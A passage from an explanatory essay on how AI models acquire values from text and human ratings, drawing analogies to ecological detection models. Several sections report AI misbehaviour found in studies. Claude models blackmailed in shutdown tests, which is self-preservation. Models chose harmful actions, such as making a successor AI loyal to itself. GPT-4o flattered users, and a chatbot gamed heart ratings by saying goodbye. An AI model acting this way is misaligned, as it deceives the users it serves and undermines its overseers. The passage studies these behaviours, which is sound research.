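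The values that people mention also depend on the kind of text. Fairness and cheating made up nearly half of the moral content on Facebook, while care for others was the most common value in the recorded conversations. *MOKA* (2023), which analysed moral events in the news, found that authority came up much more there than on social media, because the news is largely about politicians. A model trained on news would learn a different picture of what people care about from one trained on conversations, most of which nobody writes down.

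Some moral text consists almost entirely of disputes. On the Reddit forum r/AITA, which has 24 million members according to the magazine Nautilus, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster had confronted her brother for proposing at her graduation dinner. People don't ask whether they were wrong to thank the cook, because nobody disputes that norm. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) argue that survey questions are too superficial for testing models' morals, and use everyday dilemmas instead. Dilemmas show in more detail how models handle conflicts, but they can't show whether a model lacks a norm that nobody disputes.

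### Collections of written norms

Researchers have tried to fill the gap by having people write norms down. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) had crowdworkers write rules of thumb about everyday situations. Many of the situations came from the advice column Dear Abby, r/AITA and a confessions forum, all places where people mostly write because something has gone wrong.

*Moral Stories* (2020) gave writers a norm and asked them for one action that follows it and one that violates it. Writers had to avoid words such as "kindly" and "cheat" that would give the answer away. Unlike ordinary text, the dataset has as many examples of keeping a norm as of breaking it. Delphi, a model from 2021, learned from about 1.7 million moral judgments drawn from collections like this one. It could judge situations that weren't in its training data, but its judgments depended on the crowdworkers' views and on the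 situations people had thought to include.

Adults rarely mention obvious norms to each other, but they do state them when they teach children. *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* tested models with 12,383 questions based on the school curriculum. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, both from 2023, scored only slightly below people, so fairly early chatbots had learned at least some of these norms.

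### Can a model infer what nobody states?

Text can reveal norms that it doesn't state. "Sorry I'm late" presupposes that people should be on time. "I only read her diary because I was worried" implies that reading a diary needs an excuse. "He didn't even say thank you" expresses surprise, which suggests that people usually do. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of annotated texts, includes a letter to a newspaper that says it is outrageous that politicians ignore children's needs. The letter never states that politicians should attend to those needs, but readers can infer this.

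Gordon and Van Durme proposed learning from such sentences, but the models Shwartz and Choi tested in 2020 used them poorly. By 2025, models had become very good at predicting everyday norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, including many that hardly anyone can have written about, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans rated how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of the scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 9.

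GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were off by 0.68 points on average, closer than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did better than at least 98% of the participants. The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions. But *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* reports that the six models it tested clearly did better than the average person when 320 people also had to estimate the average.

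This is good evidence that models learn most everyday norms even when people rarely state them, but it doesn't show that the models inferred them from excuses and expressions of surprise. They may have learned some from etiquette guides or later tuning. Strimling and colleagues' scenarios also extend a 1974 study whose results could be in the training data.

The remaining errors are informative. The table shows five of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst, with the amount by which each model's estimate was too high or too low:

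| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Drink water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |

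Strimling and colleagues think that three of the models took "reading in church" to mean private reading, while people thought of hymns and prayers. They also suggest that books and films contain too many kisses in cinemas and too little about the people sitting behind the couple. Reading in class may be similar, since pupils do it every day but writers probably mention it mostly when a pupil is reading something else under the desk. GPT-5 got reading in class almost exactly right, though, so the error isn't inevitable. What writers leave out also doesn't obviously explain the result for the glass of water.

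These explanations came after the results. A proper test would measure how often each behaviour occurs in each place and how often people write about it, then check whether models make larger errors where these two rates differ more.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes, with error correlations of 0.29 to 0.60. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* likewise found that averaging several models helped little. Five chatbots would therefore be poor replicates in an occupancy model, because they are likely to miss the same norms.

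### Whose norms do models learn?

Strimling and colleagues studied only American norms, and people in other countries may have different ones. Two studies from 2023 found that models resemble some populations more than others. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues found that the more a country differs culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers to psychological questions resemble those of its people. Using American opinion polls, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that models not tuned on human feedback tended to resemble people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people.

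Newer models still lean towards the values of some populations. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) asked three leading models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, as if the people seeking it lived in ten different countries, and compared 840 responses with the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. It was also larger for dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, but on authority at work the advice was less individualist than the survey answers.

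Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist than the survey responses, by 0.43 points. The paper attributes this to traditional stereotypes of Japan. A stereotype can result from reporting bias, since visitors are more likely to write about what differs from home. If that happened here, more text about Japan might not help unless people who live there wrote it.

The audit tested finished models, so it can't separate the effect of web text from that of later tuning. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through the tuning stages. Most of the values they expressed came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Further training on people's preferences usually changed those values little, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express similar values. When the researchers made the preferred and rejected answers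 differ more, preference training did change the models' values. These results and the difference that Santurkar and colleagues found suggest that much of a chatbot's apparent outlook comes from a fairly small set of chosen examples.

### What do people write about AI?

Text may distort a model's concept of AI in a similar way. An AI that blackmails its makers makes a better story than one that sorts invoices, so text probably overrepresents AIs that misbehave. Unlike a distorted concept of bananas, this one could make itself true, because a model that expects AIs to misbehave might do so when told that it is an AI.

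Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by another 50 billion. One model received the ordinary text. For another, they removed most documents about AI. Two others received ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which AIs behaved either badly or well. The models then had to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in invented situations, such as whether to make a successor AI loyal to its developers or to itself. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices before any tuning:

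| Training text | Questions used to write the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had a large effect, even on questions that nobody had written matching documents for. The evidence that ordinary text does harm is weaker. Random guessing would give 50%, so the 45% may partly reflect a small model with no strong preference. The extra bad examples made no difference to the second set of questions. Removing text about AI lowered the score, but the filter removed neutral and favourable descriptions along with the bad ones.

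Tuning reduced the differences but did not eliminate them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had learned from good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model given extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found a weaker effect in a larger experiment. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. On questions like those above, good examples still helped slightly and bad ones hurt slightly. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as a model with no extra documents. When the models worked as agents, they did not differ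 significantly on average. The researchers left out safety training and acknowledge that other documents, or more of them, might work better.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests where they faced shutdown. Their safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, and the researchers think that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned about AIs from web text. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

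New stories can improve behaviour, but that doesn't prove that old stories caused the blackmail. Silicon Canals (2026) had to correct an article that presented science fiction as a proven cause. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project argue that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. They point out that Claude doesn't act like the Terminator, and that it seems to share its maker's interest in animal rights, an interest that most internet text doesn't reflect.

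The experiments are easier to reconcile if pretraining matters mainly where later training gives no guidance. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking a model about its values may not reveal which ones it acts on.

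### Which corrections could work?

Kamath and colleagues found that people mention what their instructions ask for, and asking can also bring out reasons that would otherwise go unstated. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on examples in which an assistant didn't take the harmful option, which reduced harmful behaviour in their tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. The model apparently learned much less from good behaviour without comment, which is how people follow most norms.

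Stating a rule isn't always enough either. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the tuning examples. A model that had learned about those two rules from documents followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for one that hadn't. With a smaller model, the documents raised the rate only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without worked examples. A collection of obvious norms should therefore include ordinary cases of people following them.

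Weighting training data by population, for example by giving more weight to Nigerian text, could make a model's advice less American. But Nigerian writers presumably leave out what is obvious to Nigerians, and weighting can't restore it. Averaging across countries can also produce a norm that nobody holds. If half the world's hosts expect guests to remove their shoes and half find it odd, a model needs to learn which norm applies where. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) examines whether models closer to the values of non-Western populations give more answers that violate human rights, and argues that developers have to consider both diversity and rights. Developers can't work out how to balance the two from population shares.

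Researchers could show several people the same film of a queue and count how many mention that everybody waits their turn. If each local viewer had a 2% chance of mentioning it, the researchers would need about 94 descriptions for an 85% chance of getting at least one mention. If visitors from a place without queues had a 40% chance, four would be enough. However, visitors may mistake a coincidence for a custom. The film also shows only what people do, so even a perfect description wouldn't establish that they think pushing in is wrong.

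A simpler way to find values that go unsaid in text is to ask people about particular cases. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people can't put some implicit moral norms into words, but they may still be able to judge a particular case. Strimling and colleagues' scenarios needed about 28,000 ratings. At five seconds per rating and $15 an hour, collecting that many in each of 20 countries would cost about $12,000, before translation and recruitment. The scenarios combine behaviours and situations mechanically, which also produces questions that no one would think to ask, although someone still has to choose the 37 behaviours.

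## Can values be separated from habits of rating and choosing?

Developers also shape a chatbot's values by having people judge its answers. A rating is a record, like a caption or a reported frog sighting, because somebody has to notice something about the answer, form an opinion and choose to express it. A model trained on ratings may therefore learn people's rating habits as well as their values.

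### How models learn from choices

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. The standard way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

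If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. The chance is 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier version.

Everything about an answer that sways raters ends up in its score. Suppose they choose partly by how useful an answer is (v) and partly by a habit, such as favouring confident language (h). The reward model then learns

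r = v + h

More choices make the estimate of the sum more precise but don't separate its parts, just as more eucalyptus records couldn't distinguish where the trees grew from where botanists looked without data on roads.

One such habit is *typicality bias*, a preference for familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that, when two answers were equally correct, raters tended to favour the one to which an untuned language model assigned a higher probability. A reward model that predicted these raters' choices perfectly would keep the bias.

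Typicality bias may help explain why chatbots give such similar answers. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The user or a program then picks a joke at random according to those probabilities. This restores some variety but does not change the reward model.

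Some of this bias may not be an error, because familiar wording is easier to read and raters may value that. Someone has to decide which parts of a preference belong in h before subtracting h from r.

### Which answers do users rate?

Chatbot users choose when to react to a message, whereas paid raters judge whatever pairs of answers they are given. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a message. Users added one to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts, then rewarded a chatbot for answers that were likely to get one and for being helpful and safe.

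In a live trial, the version with the strongest heart reward got 28% more hearts than the version without it. But users often give a heart when a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. It sometimes said goodbye to users who had just said hello. The heart predictor also tended to give low scores to even appropriate refusals, because users seldom give refusals hearts.

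The predictor was accurate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. It had learned when people press the heart, which depends only partly on how good the answer is.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of another deployed chatbot, describes similar habits. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, so a model trained on these ratings favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. The balance of positive and negative ratings also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model could therefore do well by recognising the type of conversation, a spurious feature. The developers decided to use such ratings only to help rank candidate answers, not as a direct target for training.

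The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. It made the model more *sycophantic*: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

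Standard tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum copy of OpenAI's first statement, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI changed several things at once and gave no figures for the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so we can't tell how much they contributed. The trial could hardly have revealed a problem with the ratings because it relied partly on them.

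People's opinions can also change after they rate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025, looking for ones that might distort users' beliefs or take decisions away from them. Users tended to rate such conversations favourably. Yet some who had sent partners or relatives a message drafted by Claude soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before the user sent the message can't reflect that regret.

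### What does silence mean?

Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 50 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down ratings. These counts are consistent with very different levels of satisfaction:

| Users who are satisfied | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% | 6% | 50% |

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that such data provide two equations for three unknowns. They tested several corrections on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer and 62.5% of the answers counted as good. They simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when an answer was bad as when it was good.

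Based on the raw ratings, only 26% of answers appeared to be good. Weighting the ratings by how often users rated each topic raised the estimate to 38%. This corrected for some topics getting more ratings than others, but not for satisfied users rating less often than dissatisfied ones. A model based on typical response rates, about 7% for satisfied users and 2.5 times that for dissatisfied ones, gave an estimate of 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Similar models without such assumptions were off by 22 to 33 percentage points.

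The assumptions suited the test, because the simulated response rates for satisfied users also averaged 7%. When the simulated users were equally likely to rate good and bad answers, the same model was off by 12.5 points, while the raw ratings were off by only 2.5.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that companies set the assumed response rates from their own counts, by supposing that about half of their answers are good. With the counts above, this gives rates of 10% and 20%, which in turn produce the estimate that 50% of users are satisfied. Once the counts are known, an assumption about response rates is also an assumption about quality, although Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the assumptions concern only how people respond.

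Some developers use actions instead of ratings, such as whether a user copies an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copy as

copied = liked × acted on it

where each part is either 0 or 1. This has the same form as presence × detection. People may copy a useful fact but rarely copy a friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it. Wang and colleagues trained one network to estimate the chance that a user likes an answer and another to estimate the chance that the user would act on it. On one dataset, their method explained 52% of the variation in the true judgments, compared with 15% for a model that treated every uncopied answer as disliked.

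The copying in these tests was simulated too. Swapping the two estimates would predict the copies equally well, so the copies alone don't determine which estimate represents liking. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, but only if the method already assigns the right probabilities to the different reasons for silence.

### Does it help to ask more kinds of people?

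*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in many countries, including samples chosen to match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. It focused on controversial topics and questions about values. Each rating is linked to the rater's background and stated preferences, so researchers can compare groups, or compare what people say they want with what they choose.

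Recruiting raters more widely corrects uneven coverage, but it doesn't remove a habit that raters everywhere share. Even a sample that matches the census includes only people willing to do rating work.

Ratings also depend on which answers raters can choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, argues that a model can't learn certain preferences from data collected in the usual ways. This could happen if the answers in each pair are too alike. When both are long and cheerful, raters can't show that they would prefer a short, dry one, and recruiting more raters won't help.

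### Can behaviour reveal what somebody wants?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could separate wants from habits by watching everything a person does. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's policy π, meaning what they would do in every situation, and has to find a planner and a reward function such that

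p(R) = π

Any reward function can fit a person's behaviour if it is paired with the right planner, meaning a rule that turns rewards into actions. Suppose we claim that a man wants only to hop on one leg. We can pair this claim with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs what he actually does. The pair predicts his behaviour perfectly, and implies that he wants to hop but is very bad at acting on that desire. Watching him for longer can't refute this, because the observer already knows what he would do in every situation.

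The obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They show that these absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
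- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails.

Applying the planner to the reward function in any explanation that fits produces the policy, and this step takes very little extra code. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each absurd explanation is close to this minimum because it consists of the policy plus a few lines of code.

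A realistic explanation has to include more information, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes realistic explanations longer, but they don't prove it.

They do prove that somebody who wants R behaves exactly like somebody who wants the opposite of R and plans backwards, and that the two descriptions are about equally long. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine even whether people want something or want to avoid it. These results depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic explanation is very short, but they hold for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

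Royle and Link's occupancy model has a similar symmetry, which they resolved by assuming that observers record a species more often where it is present than where it is absent. The equivalent assumption here, that people usually choose what they want, is also sensible, but neither assumption comes from the data.

The assumption is much more useful for frog surveys than for inferring people's values. With it, repeat visits are enough to estimate both occupancy and detection, provided the visits are independent and detection doesn't vary too much. Repeated choices by one person all come from the same planner. They can show how often the person wavers, but a bias that affects every choice in the same way looks just like a preference. The same problem would arise if a single observer who couldn't hear high-pitched calls made every visit to a pond. Adding other people helps only if they have different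 biases.

### What if the model of human error is wrong?

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of separating values from these habits. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions about wants and mistakes, called *normative assumptions* in the paper. Researchers have built several of these into their methods. Many researchers treat people as "noisily rational", meaning they usually choose the better option and make random mistakes. Others allow for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with preferences.

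The result can depend heavily on the assumed bias. Suppose a shopper prefers fruit to crisps by 1 unit on the Bradley–Terry scale, but the crisps are beside the till, which adds 2 units to their appeal. She buys crisps 73% of the time. A researcher who sees only her purchases would reach one of these conclusions:

| Assumed effect of the till | Inferred preference |
|---|---|
| 0 | Crisps, by 1 |
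| 1 | Neither |
| 2 | Fruit, by 1 |
| 3 | Fruit, by 2 |

All four rows predict her purchases equally well, and watching more purchases would only make the researcher more confident in whichever row they had assumed. The top row is the noisily rational model. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which repeated mistakes of the same kind misled such models. They also warn that a wrong model of people's reward functions can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

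An experiment could measure the till's effect on her choices, but the researcher would still have to decide which situation reflects what she wants. If the shop moved the crisps to the back and she then bought them 27% of the time, the researcher would know that the till adds 2 units. If the till only tempts her, this suggests she prefers fruit. But she may like crisps and forget about them unless she sees them, and her purchases would be the same in either case.

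### What would an ecologist change?

An ecologist would probably start by asking users from a random sample of conversations whether they were satisfied. In the earlier example, if 320 of 400 said yes, satisfaction would be about 80%, give or take 4 points. The company could then estimate that roughly 6% of satisfied users and 50% of dissatisfied ones rate without being asked. It could use these rates to correct later ratings until the users or the buttons changed. As with the kitchen survey, the company should follow up with people who don't reply.

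This would correct for who rates but not for what they like, so a random sample of users might have approved of the sycophantic GPT-4o too. The company could detect that kind of problem by asking some users again a week later, or by having people who weren't part of the conversation judge the advice.

Companies could also log when users had a chance to give feedback and didn't. Han and colleagues counted every message without a heart as a 0, so their data didn't distinguish users who disliked the answer from those who never read it or didn't know about the heart. A log could record whether the answer appeared on the screen, how long it stayed there and whether the user had ever used the heart. This would rule out some reasons for a missing heart, though it wouldn't explain every case.

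Researchers can measure some habits directly by varying how they present the question. Suppose raters choose answer A 70% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. On the Bradley–Terry scale, A's lead is 0.85 on the left and 0 on the right. Its lead apart from position is the average of these, about 0.42. Being on the left adds another 0.42, and being on the right subtracts the same amount. Without the effect of position, A would win about 60% of the time.

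This works because nobody thinks that being on the left makes an answer better. Asking raters for their reasons wouldn't be enough. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet none mentioned position. Familiarity is harder to test because researchers can't make a text less familiar without changing it.

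Finally, developers could model each rater separately, much as Dawid and Skene estimated each observer's error rates. This requires knowing who gave each rating, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference datasets don't reliably identify their raters and detailed records of who received which task are often missing.

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that every question has one right answer. If seven raters in ten consistently prefer comforting replies and three prefer blunt ones, the method would assign the three high error rates, even though they may just want something different.

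### Is there a value before anybody asks?

A frog is either in the pond or not, whether or not anybody visits. A preference may not exist until somebody asks about it.

Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers. In four of each person's 20 trials, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants didn't object in 91% of these 200 trials, and many gave reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected.

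This doesn't prove the original choices were arbitrary. The participants were reading unfamiliar text and couldn't see the two answers side by side, so some may have forgotten which they had picked. Others may have noticed and said nothing, and 40% showed some sign of awareness. But Wu also cites experiments in which the swap changed what people wanted afterwards. People whose choice between faces had been switched made later choices in line with the switch, and people whose political answers had been reversed changed how they intended to vote.

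In ecological terms, this violates closure, because the visit itself can add a frog to the pond or remove one. More visits don't solve the problem, since each may change what is found on the next.

Some preferences are firmer than others. In the earlier experiments that Wu describes, people noticed 13% of swapped faces at the time, but between 33% and 50% of swapped answers on moral questions. Developers could ask about the same thing in several ways and treat an answer that stays the same as better evidence of a value. Where the answers keep changing, "undecided" may be a more accurate record than an average. Developers would still have to choose whether to count a quick reaction, a considered judgment or an opinion formed after hearing the other side, with no independent way to check which is right.

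Choosing the weights is also a moral decision. Suppose the three raters in ten who prefer blunt replies come from countries with 60% of the world's people, and that their compatriots agree with them. If every rater counts equally, comforting replies win by 70% to 30%. If the developer weights the raters by population, blunt replies win by 60% to 40%. Inverse-probability weights can correct the sample once somebody has chosen whom it should represent. That group might be the chatbot's users, everybody in the world, or the people its answers affect, including the relative who receives a message that Claude drafted. An ecologist can count every square kilometre equally because the question is about area. A developer can learn from a census how many people live in Nigeria, but not how much their views should count when somebody in Norway asks for advice.
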